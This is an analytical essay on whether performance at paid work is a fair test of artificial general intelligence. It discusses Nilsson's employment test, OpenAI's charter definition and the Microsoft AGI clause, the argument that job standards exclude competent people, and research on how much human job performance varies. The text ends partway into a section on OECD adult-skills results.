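# Is performance at paid work a fair test of general intelligence, when people differ so much in competence?

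## What does it mean to judge a machine's intelligence by the jobs it can do?

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many different kinds of problem, including new ones. Most adults show it daily. The same person can follow a recipe, calm a frightened child, learn a card game and work out why the car will not start. Researchers disagree about how broad and how strong the ability must be to count as general intelligence.

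They contrast it with the narrow system, a machine that does one kind of task or a few, perhaps better than any human, but cannot apply that ability to others. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies long numbers faster and more accurately than any person but can only do arithmetic. A chess program is a less obvious case, since people long took strong chess as the mark of a powerful mind. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not apply its skill to any other problem unless humans substantially reprogrammed it. They say the same of IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. They compare adapting its technology to insurance or call-centre work to something like performing brain surgery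 on a person who meets a new sort of task.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence, however that is defined. Combining narrow systems does not obviously produce one. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow programs and is terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. MIRI concedes that individual people are similarly uneven, but people can transfer what they learn in one field to another, which the Kludge AI would not necessarily be able to do.

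Nobody can observe general intelligence directly, so judging whether a machine has it requires an outward sign. Some definitions are based on paid work. Under the strict version, called the job standard, a machine is generally intelligent if and only if it does most economically valuable work at human level or better.

### From Gubrud to OpenAI's charter

The term AGI comes from Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for governments to control. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* credits Gubrud, a physicist, with introducing the term. Gubrud's definition of AGI has three parts. The systems must be at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, they must be able to learn general knowledge and reason with it, and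 they must be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

The third part matters most. Gubrud wrote that such systems need not be conscious or have any competence that their application does not require. They need only be able to replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. He emphasized replacement because of his subject. People limit the pace of industry and war because they tire, make mistakes and resist orders. A machine that can replace them removes that limit, whatever goes on inside it.

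Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, turned the idea into a test in 2005. He wanted it to replace the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Critics had complained for years that this test was too behavioural, too oriented to language and not grounded in the physical world, as Cohen (2005) summarises in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*. In a passage reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, Nilsson instead reasons that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things humans do, including their jobs.

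Hence the employment test. Take a list of the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and find out which of them AI programs can perform acceptably. Nilsson drew on the classifications of America's Job Bank, which ran to more than 1,500 jobs according to his lecture slides, Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. His sample of 22 includes financial examiner, computer programmer and geographer, and also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor. The measure of progress is a simple fraction:

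progress = (jobs that machines can do acceptably) ÷ (jobs on the list)

If machines could do 300 of the 1,500 jobs on a list, the score would be 20 per cent. Researchers could use this score to measure their progress, whereas Turing's test gives only a pass or a fail. Including jobs such as dishwasher and roofer's helper also answers the complaint that Turing's test covers language but not the physical world. The complaint about behaviour still applies, since Nilsson too looks only at what the machine does.

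MIRI notes that he later changed the test to ask whether we can automate a job, rather than whether anyone has done so, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did. This change keeps wages, laws and customers' tastes from affecting the score. If a machine could do everything a hotel receptionist does, the job counts toward the score even if every hotel keeps hiring people.

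Nilsson expected colleagues to call the test far too difficult. He answered that "humans do all of those things". That is true of humans collectively but not of any one person, which leads to the exclusion argument, the objection that competent people would fail the standard.

Adams and eleven colleagues, whose article grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee, argued that human general intelligence is so varied that a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI is practically impossible. They adopted Nilsson's goal because a pragmatic, high-level goal was the best they could agree on. They used it only to define the end point, and turned to theories of how children develop to describe the path there.

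In the passage they quote, Nilsson makes a weaker claim than the job standard. He wrote that real human-level AI would "necessarily imply" that most of the tasks humans perform for pay could be automated. This leaves open whether one machine, or many special-purpose machines, could automate most paid tasks without human-level intelligence. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach.

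The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company that later built ChatGPT, commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so a system counts as AGI if and only if it fits that description. OpenAI was defining a term in a mission statement and did not offer a theory of intelligence.

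### The case for using work

Earlier milestones turned out to be poor signs of general intelligence, which helps explain the appeal of judging machines by the jobs they can do. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". They allowed that someone might find a trick that worked as differently from human thought as a wheel does from a leg, but saw none coming. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good still expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring machine ultra-intelligence very close. MIRI, which collects these predictions, adds that an AI scientist of the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car as proof of AGI, but Google built one partly by mapping in advance almost every road it would use.

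Any single task may have a shortcut, even if people need a lot of intelligence to do it. A list of 1,500 occupations is much harder to shortcut, because a trick that works for proofreading won't help much with repairing small engines. MIRI leaned towards the employment test as its working definition, and ranked it the most demanding of four tests, above a strict Turing test, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and earning a university degree.

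Work is also hard to fake. The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* replaces the question of whether AI can think with whether it can "hold down a job". A job lasts for months rather than the half hour of an impressive conversation, and in that time instructions change, customers complain, and somebody loses money when the work is wrong. An employer can see all this without having a view on consciousness.

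Exams are weaker evidence of a machine's intelligence than work is. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, points out that people who design tests for humans assume the test takers share the basic features of human intelligence. An examiner who passes a lorry driver need not check that the driver understands why a child may follow a ball into the road. Nobody can assume such things of a machine. This counts against MIRI's suggestion of running the employment test with a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial licence. Watching the machine do the work over time would be slower and more expensive, but it would preserve most of what makes work good evidence of intelligence.

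Davis's second point is more of a problem for the standard. A new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. Electric street lighting ended the lamplighter's job without any machine learning to climb a ladder. So a job can vanish without any machine having shown the abilities of the person who held it, and anyone scoring the employment test has to separate these cases from those in which a machine has shown those abilities.

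The last argument for judging machines by the jobs they can do concerns consequences. Champion-level chess computers changed chess, but machines that could do most paid work would change wages, the distribution of power and, on Gubrud's account, the likelihood of war. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reserves the term AGI for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that run for months. It then turns directly to the effects on employment and security. For anticipating such effects, a definition based on work identifies the right event, even if it turns out to be a poor account of intelligence.

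Critics doubt that AI should be measured by market value at all. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, single out OpenAI's definition of AGI and object that it reduces complex social, engineering and scientific questions to economic metrics. Their objection holds for measuring intelligence as well as for setting research goals. Pay depends on what buyers want and how many people can supply it, so a parent at home can solve a dozen unforeseen problems and earn nothing for it.

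### What the charter leaves open

OpenAI's definition is eleven words long, and someone who wanted to apply it would have to make a decision about nearly every one.

"Work" could mean jobs or tasks. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks and a machine can do nine of them. It does 90 per cent of the tasks but cannot hold a single job. "Most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all, and the answer also depends on how we weight the jobs or tasks. Imagine an economy of 100 workers: 70 carers who earn $30,000 a year, 20 programmers who earn $100,000 and 10 lawyers who earn $200,000. A machine outperforms the programmers and the lawyers but cannot do care work. It covers two of the three occupations and about 66 per cent of the wages, but only 30 per cent of the workers, so it is AGI by the first two measures but not by the third.

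Whether physical work belongs in the total matters just as much. If the carers are left out because their work takes a body, the same machine scores 100 per cent by every count. Nilsson's list plainly includes jobs that require robots, METR sets physical work aside, and OpenAI's charter doesn't mention it. The date matters too, because the work people pay for in 2040 will differ from the work they paid for in 2018, especially if machines have taken over much of that earlier work.

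An artificial bookkeeper exactly as good as a competent human one does not "outperform" her. Read literally, the charter's definition of AGI would therefore exclude a perfect artificial copy of a human being, unless working faster or more cheaply counts as outperforming. Nilsson asked only for acceptable work. The charter's "humans" could mean adults in general, typical members of each trade, or the best in it. Most adults cannot draft a tax opinion, so beating the average adult at tax law shows little.

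OpenAI does not specify how much supervision would stop a system from being "highly autonomous", or whether the plural "systems" allows a collection of specialised machines to qualify together. The answer to the second question determines whether something like MIRI's Kludge AI would count as general if it were good enough at enough jobs.

| Definition | How much work | How well | Physical work |
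|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | essentially any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence | well enough to replace a human brain | control of physical operations, such as flying an aircraft |
| Employment test | a fraction of listed jobs | acceptably | included |
| OpenAI | most economically valuable work | better than humans | not specified |
| METR | the vast majority | at an expert level | excluded |

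### The AGI clause

For nearly seven years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences for Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Willison (2026) follows what happened to that phrase in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under the agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so those rights depended on what counted as AGI.

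The charter's sentence was too loose for that purpose, and the companies used other criteria instead. The news site The Information reported in December 2024, citing documents, that a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This tests earnings but doesn't require breadth, so one very lucrative narrow product could in principle meet it. The same is true of the test that the AI entrepreneur Suleyman (2023) proposed in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*.

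In October 2025 Microsoft announced a new agreement with OpenAI in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2025). Under the agreement, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The agreement also made such a declaration matter less, because Microsoft secured rights through 2032 that covered even models built after AGI.

The AGI clause is now gone. Under the terms the companies announced on 27 April 2026, Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both take this as the end of the clause, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel and any duty to announce AGI are gone too.

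OpenAI still uses the term AGI. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which the company's chief executive published the day before the new terms, repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, with its 2018 sentence unchanged.

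## Would a standard based on jobs exclude competent people?

A good nurse can calm a confused patient, notice that a dose looks wrong and learn to use a new pump in an afternoon. She probably cannot rewire a house, audit a bank or interpret at a trial. If general intelligence requires human-level performance at most economically valuable work, she lacks it. The exclusion argument treats this result as a reason to reject the job standard. In full, it runs:

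1. According to the job standard, a machine has general intelligence only if it does most economically valuable work at human level or better.
2. Whatever general intelligence demands of a machine, it also demands of a person.
3. Competent people do not do most economically valuable work at human level.
4. Competent people have general intelligence.
5. So the job standard is false.

If the standard were correct, premises 2 and 3 would imply that competent people lack general intelligence, which premise 4 denies. Premise 2 is easy to overlook because OpenAI's charter and similar definitions mention only machines. Without it, a defender of the standard could say that general intelligence means different things for people and machines, so the example of the nurse would be irrelevant.

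Premise 3 has a strong version, in which every human being fails the standard, and a modest one, in which many competent people fail it. The strong version is riskier because someone might claim that, with a few weeks' training for each job and a command of every language, they could do more than half of human jobs, since cashiers and assembly-line workers learn their work quickly. That is fairly plausible if "half" is measured by number of workers, but much less so if it is measured by number of distinct occupations. The modest version avoids this dispute, and it is enough because even one competent person who fails would show that the standard demands too much.

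### Three statements of the argument

Someone might propose that an AI able to replace people in more than half of all jobs is certainly an AGI, because an average person can do an average number of jobs after some training. A critic could reply that nobody has ever been able to do half of all jobs. The proposal would therefore count only a superintelligence, a machine far beyond any human, and exclude a machine that only matched a human. The proposer's reason also doesn't support a threshold of half. If the average person could learn 30 of 1,500 occupations, the average number would be 30, while half of the occupations would be 750.

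*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a 2025 post on the web forum LessWrong, criticizes a stricter kind of definition, which requires a machine to do anything that any human can do on a computer. Because Einstein was human, the machine would have to match him at physics, and match the best person in every other field. The post objects that people present this as a human-level milestone and then call it distant because current models don't meet a standard that almost no human meets. It argues that any definition should include at least the average person, and that the word "superintelligence" should be reserved for systems that match the best humans at everything.

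The job standard is less strict, since a machine could do "most" work without any talent for physics. It still requires a range of skills that the nurse does not have.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) used the argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, to support their claim that machines already have general intelligence. In their view, general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like design or abilities beyond those of people. They point out that nobody doubts the general intelligence of Marie Curie or Albert Einstein, though neither had mastered every field. They also object to the standards that industry leaders set. Johnson reports for the University of California that they regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of its definition.

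Chen and colleagues conclude that today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, qualify as generally intelligent. This doesn't follow from the exclusion argument alone, because a machine could still fail a lower standard. So they also rely on three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They hold that the leading models have reached the first two.

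If the second tier were a requirement, it would exclude most people too, since most would not win an olympiad medal. Chen and colleagues treat it as evidence instead, and they point out that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. But a gap in a person's skills may differ from a gap in a machine's. Curie could presumably have learned bookkeeping if she had needed to, but her example doesn't show whether a language model could fill its own gaps in the same way.

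### One person for every job, or one person for all of them

The phrase "what humans can do" has two meanings. It may mean that for every job, some person can do it. It may also mean that some person can do every job. If C(p, j) stands for "person p can do job j", logicians write the two claims like this:

- for every job, some person: ∀j ∃p C(p, j)
- some person, for every job: ∃p ∀j C(p, j)

The second claim implies the first, but not vice versa. A village with five people and five jobs shows the difference. Each villager can do two of the jobs, and each job has two villagers who can do it.

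| | Nursing | Bookkeeping | Wiring | Cooking | Translating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | yes | yes | no | no | no | 2 of 5 |
| Ben | no | yes | yes | no | no | 2 of 5 |
| Carla | no | no | yes | yes | no | 2 of 5 |
| Dev | no | no | no | yes | yes | 2 of 5 |
| Ewa | yes | no | no | no | yes | 2 of 5 |
| Composite human | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 of 5 |

The last row describes a composite human, an imaginary person with the combined abilities of many people. If "most" means at least three of the five jobs, the composite human passes easily, but all five villagers fail because each can do only two (40 per cent). An exact artificial copy of Amina would also fail. A machine that could nurse, keep books and wire a house would pass even though it couldn't cook or translate, and it could do more of the five jobs than anyone in the village.

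Nilsson's remark that humans do all the jobs on his list is true in the first sense, but the exclusion argument relies on the second. Chen and colleagues start from a working definition with the same ambiguity: a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks "a human can do". This is a modest requirement if "a human" means some particular person, but a very demanding one if it means anybody at all.

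OpenAI's charter leaves open whether to count jobs or workers, and counting workers changes the result. Suppose the village represents an economy of 100 workers: 40 cooks, 20 translators, 15 nurses, 15 bookkeepers and 10 electricians. Dev's two jobs now cover 60 workers, so he passes. Carla's jobs cover exactly 50, which is not most, and the other three people cover fewer. The strong version of the exclusion argument is false in this economy because one person passes, but the modest version is still true, since four competent people fail.

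Comparing a machine with all the villagers together can be reasonable. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) examine the assumptions behind definitions of AGI, including the idea that intelligence belongs to individuals. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an exception. He thinks machines should also be compared with humanity's combined intellectual capability, and he treats firms, academic communities and countries as ways of increasing intelligence. Someone who wants to know whether a machine could replace a workforce has good reason to compare it with a workforce. But then "human level" means the level of an organised group, and a machine that falls short may still match any member of the group.

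### What the argument refutes

The words "if and only if" in the job standard make doing most paid work both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. The nurse is a counterexample to the claim that it is necessary, because she has general intelligence but cannot do most paid work. Her case does not test the claim that it is sufficient, since a counterexample to that would be a machine that does most paid work but lacks general intelligence.

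A person who accepts the exclusion argument can still treat success across most jobs as proof of general intelligence, as long as they stop treating failure as proof that someone lacks it. Similarly, lifting 200 kilograms shows that someone is strong, but failing to lift it doesn't show that they are weak.

That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know when AGI arrives. Suppose engineers build the copy of Amina first and then widen its abilities job by job. An observer who waits for the third job will recognise general intelligence late, because, by premise 4, the machine already had it when it could do two. OpenAI's charter is open to this objection because it defines AGI, which means that any system that doesn't meet its standard is not AGI.

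Nilsson's claim that human-level AI would "necessarily imply" the possibility of automating most paid tasks seems open to the same objection. His wish for machines that people could teach suggests a reply. Suppose that Amina, before she learned a trade, could have learned any one of the five jobs. Engineers could build a machine with the younger Amina's capacity to learn, make five copies, and train each for a different job. Together the copies would automate all the work in the village, though each could do only one job. So a machine with a single person's capacity to learn could make most work automatable without having all the skills of the composite human. This reply depends on the capacity to learn, which a score for jobs already mastered does not measure.

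In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that meeting the working definition of Chen and colleagues isn't sufficient for intelligence. He imagines a gigantic look-up table that pairs every possible typed input with a suitable reply. The table could handle any task that consists of typing, but only the people who compiled it would deserve to be called intelligent.

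Maudlin accepts that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe. The example still shows that giving the right outputs is not, by definition, the same as being intelligent, which is all he needs it to show. It is a weaker objection to using outputs as evidence of intelligence, because nobody could build the table, so no employer will ever mistake one for a competent translator. Maudlin also says that language models are unintelligent systems of a practical size, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues dispute.

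### People as the model cases

Premise 4 is that competent people have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues build on this, calling humans "paradigm examples" and contrasting them with a pocket calculator. They admit that no sharp line separates the two. They start from clear cases and work outwards, as people do with many words they cannot define.

They also set aside the view that general intelligence does not exist, even in humans, because they consider it too remote from most discussion of AI. Kenny Easwaran, another commenter on Daily Nous, sees this dismissal as the important step in their argument. Alan Turing defined universality precisely for computing machines. A universal machine can do what any other such machine does once it has a description of that machine. Easwaran doubts that Turing would have extended the idea to intelligence.

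If nobody is generally intelligent, premise 4 is false and the exclusion argument fails. But this does little to help defenders of the job standard, because "human level" would then refer to a level of something humans do not have. They would also need a new account of what separates a person from a calculator.

A defender does better to attack premise 2, which applies one standard to people and machines. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter replying to Chen and colleagues, Vannacci (2026) argues that the two cases differ. We formed the concept of intelligence by looking at humans, and we have no rival explanation of what they do. Engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text, and in Vannacci's view this known mechanism explains the models' behaviour without assuming that they understand anything. He would accept that a machine is intelligent only on evidence that the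 mechanism could not fully explain.

That condition is hard to defend. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour through the workings of nerve cells, we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent. Even if Vannacci is right about the evidence, his point doesn't support the job standard. It gives a reason to require a different kind of evidence from machines rather than a larger number of jobs, because a machine could do every job on Nilsson's list and still fail Vannacci's test.

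One reader's comment on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) offers a reason to expect more breadth from a machine. A language model has access to vast data, memory, computing power and energy. A human with the same resources would presumably match the number theorists at number theory and the physicists at physics, so the reader thinks it is lenient to excuse a machine for falling short of this because no ordinary human could do it. The reader compares this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, measuring it against a bird and announcing that we have achieved flight. The reader suggests that perhaps a machine should have to equal a human who uses the same amount of energy and space.

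This is the best case against premise 2, since it explains why we might excuse a shortage of skills in Einstein, who had only one lifetime to learn, but not in a machine. However, the reader has proposed a measure of efficiency, and the number of occupations a machine can cover measures efficiency poorly. If the standard depends on resources, a machine that does the same bookkeeping with a tenth of the electricity becomes more intelligent, although it can do exactly the same jobs.

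### The reply from purpose

Other defenders accept that their definition excludes nearly everybody and do not consider this a defect. They think people need the term AGI for a machine with very large effects, which one more mind as capable as a nurse's would not have. A commenter on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that a definition is bad if it *includes* most humans. The commenter says that most people cannot do the things that make humanity's achievements interesting, and that readers who have heard for years that AGI might kill everyone will naturally take the term to mean something that could. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, likewise accuses Chen and colleagues of redefining what AGI has historically meant.

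*AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, compares AGI to the word processor. Handling words involves many separate abilities, and people still earn a living by writing, yet everyone knows what a word processor is and how thoroughly it changed the work of a 1960s secretary. AGI could similarly be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks that people use it instead of hiring someone. It would not need to do all of them, and "general intelligence" would not need to name anything real in the mind.

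If AGI is a kind of product, premise 2 loses its appeal. Nobody thinks the definition of a word processor is wrong because it excludes typists. But the job standard is then no longer an account of intelligence. A machine could have as much general intelligence as any person without being AGI. Chen and colleagues claim only that language models have this much general intelligence.

The history of the term does not settle which purpose it should serve. Gubrud, who used it first, was thinking about effects on industry and war. But Shane Legg suggested the same phrase in 2002 to Ben Goertzel, who was looking for a book title and learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. Most adults fit Goertzel's loose definition, quoted in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, of systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems and learn to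 solve others they did not know about when they were created.

The LessWrong post adds that the famous warnings are mostly about superintelligence. Bostrom's book is called *Superintelligence*, and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, also attributes human extinction to superintelligence. If the dangerous machine already has its own name, "AGI" can mean something closer to a person. This answers the commenter's worry about extinction, but it is a weaker objection to OpenAI's definition, because a machine could take over most paid work and change millions of lives without being superintelligent.

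The reply from purpose also assumes that large effects begin when machines reach a particular level of ability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny this in *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which gave the Manhattan Project a real milestone because nobody could miss the explosion and its consequences were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Before businesses can benefit from a new technology, they have to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to adapt their laws. This took decades with electricity and computers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move to other tasks as machines make the old ones cheap.

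Narayanan and Kapoor grant that if AI met OpenAI's definition by outperforming all humans at most economically valuable work, the impact would be beyond question. But they object that the definition describes the state of the world, and so cannot describe an AI system on its own. They give the example of a medical researcher, whose job includes running large experiments on people. Society may refuse to let a machine do this, however able it is. The machine then could not outperform the researcher at the job, for reasons unrelated to its intelligence.

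Nilsson's later version of his test asks only whether machines *could* do a job, which seems to avoid this difficulty. But Narayanan and Kapoor think we could not find out whether they could, because no laboratory can convincingly reproduce the messiness of a real workplace. People would learn what a system can do only by putting it to work almost everywhere, and by then many of the effects would already have happened.

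People disagree about how closely AI's effects follow its ability. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan says that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks in real organisations, and that this limits the speed of change. Cotra raises the possibility that more capable systems will carry over more of what they learn in fields where data is easy to collect. A system that learned bookkeeping from a million simulated ledgers might then need only a week in a real office. The more often this happens, the more closely effects will follow ability, which would make a threshold based on ability more useful.

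Even on Narayanan and Kapoor's view, slow effects can be very large, and "machines do most paid work" can still be a good description of a transformed economy. But their argument undermines the idea that we can inspect a machine, find that it has crossed a line and infer that the transformation will follow. The reply from purpose depends on that inference, because it defends AGI as a label for a kind of machine.

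### Misclassifying people and wronging them

Saying that the nurse lacks general intelligence would be mistaken, but it would not necessarily wrong her. OpenAI wrote its definition for machines, and an engineer who uses it to decide whether a program counts as AGI does her no harm. She would have a complaint if someone used the same standard to decide her pay, her legal rights or how seriously to take what she says.

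Still, to call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues classify intelligence as a thick concept, the philosophers' term for a concept, such as health, that both describes and evaluates. A definition of intelligence therefore involves a judgement about which abilities are worth having. A definition that counts only economically valuable work implies that other work has less value, and one that requires mastery of many fields ignores the fact that, as they put it, "not all humans are similarly polymathic".

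They connect this to the history of intelligence testing, which critics have called racist and ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. Disability advocates object that standard tests don't account for how a disabled person can perform in a wider social setting. The same objection applies to judging minds by jobs. A deaf bookkeeper might fail at a firm that gives every instruction by telephone and do well at one that uses email. Her mind is the same at both firms, so an observer who measured her intelligence by the first job would misclassify her, and an employer who turned her away on that basis would wrong her. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of a medical researcher to make a similar point about machines, that performance at work depends on the workplace as well as the worker.

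A lower bar would still exclude some people. The LessWrong post proposes a definition that admits the average person and "arguably most humans", which would leave out infants and some people with severe intellectual disabilities. If exclusion is an injury, this definition injures fewer people than the job standard does, but they are the people others most often underrate. It is safer to deny that a test for machines measures anyone's worth, wherever the bar is set.

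People can also be excluded from choosing the definition. In their 2025 paper against making AGI the main goal of AI research, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use "normalized exclusion" to mean that the communities AI will affect, and experts outside computer science, have little say over what researchers try to build. One of their examples is the profit threshold for AGI that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on. They doubt that a goal based on profit will produce the most useful products, especially for minorities. This complaint does not depend on the exclusion argument, because nurses could easily meet a definition of AGI that they had no part in choosing.

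## How much do people differ in the work they can do?

One bookkeeper may close twice as many accounts a week as another at the same firm, though neither could wire a house. They differ in output within one job, which is separate from how many different jobs each can do. The third premise of the exclusion argument, that competent people cannot do most paid work, depends on how many different jobs a person can do.

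Some notation helps to keep these apart. Let q(p, j) be how well person p does job j, and let m(j) be the lowest performance that counts as human level in that job. Differences in output within a job are differences in q between people when j stays the same. A person's breadth is the share of jobs in which that person reaches the required level:

breadth of p = (number of jobs where q(p, j) ≥ m(j)) ÷ (number of jobs on the list)

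Amina, the villager who could nurse and keep books, had a breadth of two jobs out of five, or 40 per cent. If "human level" in nursing meant matching the village's best nurse, and Amina was not the best, her breadth would drop to 20 per cent with no loss of skill. So differences in skill between people doing the same job also affect breadth, through the choice of m(j).

### Workers in the same job

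Employers have an obvious interest in how much workers differ, because the more they differ, the more a firm gains by choosing well. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, tested whether the differences are larger in complex jobs, meaning those that require workers to process more information. They used the standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the average, and expressed it as a percentage of average output:

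spread = 100 × (standard deviation of output ÷ average output)

If bookkeepers close 50 accounts a week on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the spread is 20 per cent.

Hunter and colleagues corrected raw output figures for two opposite errors, which earlier researchers had not done. A week's count includes luck, such as a broken machine or an easy batch of orders, which makes workers look more different than they are. But employers turn away weak applicants and dismiss some poor performers, so the staff who remain are more alike than all the people who might have done the job.

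After the corrections, the spread was about 19 per cent in low-complexity jobs, 32 per cent in medium-complexity jobs and 48 per cent in high-complexity jobs. Sales jobs, treated separately, had considerably larger spreads. The table shows what these percentages mean if the average worker produces 100 units.

| Complexity of job | Spread | One standard deviation below average | One standard deviation above average | Ratio |
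|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 81 units | 119 units | 1.5 to 1 |
| Medium | 32% | 68 units | 132 units | 1.9 to 1 |
| High | 48% | 52 units | 148 units | 2.8 to 1 |

If output follows a normal curve (a symmetrical bell shape with most people near the average), about two-thirds of people fall between the two middle columns, and the best workers in simple jobs don't stand out by much. With a spread of 19 per cent, the top 1 per cent would produce about 1.5 per cent of all output, and with a spread of 32 per cent, about 1.9 per cent. A summary quoted in the online discussion *How much does performance differ between people* gives their share as 3 to 3.7 per cent in jobs such as cook or mail carrier. That is about twice the share a normal curve with these spreads would give, so either the curve or the figure must be wrong.

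### Stars and the shape of the curve

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argue in *The Best and the Rest* that performance follows a power law rather than a normal curve, with most people below the average and a few producing an enormous amount. They gathered 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and fitted both models to each sample. The power law fit better in 186 of them.

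Their largest study counted articles in the top five journals of 54 academic fields between January 2000 and June 2009. In agriculture, a normal curve predicts that about 35 of the 25,006 researchers would have ten or more articles, but 460 did. Members of the US House of Representatives show a similar pattern. A normal curve predicts that no more than 13 of the 8,976 people who have served there would last more than 13 terms, but 173 did.

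These results show that the normal curve fits such data badly, but they are weaker evidence for a power law. The agricultural researchers averaged 1.91 articles, with a standard deviation of 2.54. A normal curve with those values would put more than a fifth of them below zero articles, when everyone in the sample had published at least one. Because the normal curve was so unlikely to fit, many other lopsided curves might also have fit better than it did.

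Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, suggest that the extreme results may come from the way O’Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. They list seven conditions that a measure must meet to support conclusions about job performance. Among other things, it must reflect what workers do and combine many kinds of behaviour. Nominations for an Emmy, an American television award, seem to fail both of these conditions. Voters decide who is nominated, and an actor who works well all year in a series that few people watch may never be chosen.

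O'Boyle and Aguinis used such measures instead of supervisors' ratings because firms often tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve, which would have settled the result in advance. But their samples come from occupations where people compete for a few prizes or places, so Hunter and colleagues' figures are a better guide to how much bookkeepers or cooks differ, and O'Boyle and Aguinis's to how often extraordinary success occurs in science or sport.

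The shape of the curve affects what "human level" can mean in the job standard. In O'Boyle and Aguinis's data, 65.8 per cent of researchers published less than the average for researchers, and 83.3 per cent of Emmy nominees had fewer nominations than the average nominee. If human level means average output, most of these people fall short of it in their own profession. Using the median instead would reduce the share who fall short to half.

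None of this shows how many jobs a person can do. Even if every bookkeeper closed exactly 50 accounts a week, most still couldn't wire a house.

### Reading, arithmetic and unfamiliar problems

Many jobs require the same basic skills, so a person who reads poorly is at a disadvantage in hundreds of them. The best international evidence on these skills comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs every ten years. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives results for people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies.

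The literacy tasks require people to find, understand and evaluate information in written texts. The numeracy tasks use mathematics that comes up in adult life. The adaptive problem-solving tasks require people to reach a goal in a changing situation when no method is immediately available, which makes them the closest of the three to a test of general intelligence.

The OECD places people and tasks on the same scale, from 0 to 500, and divides the scale into levels. It describes each level by the tasks whose difficulty matches the scores of the people in it. The table gives the average share of adults at each level across the participating OECD countries and economies.

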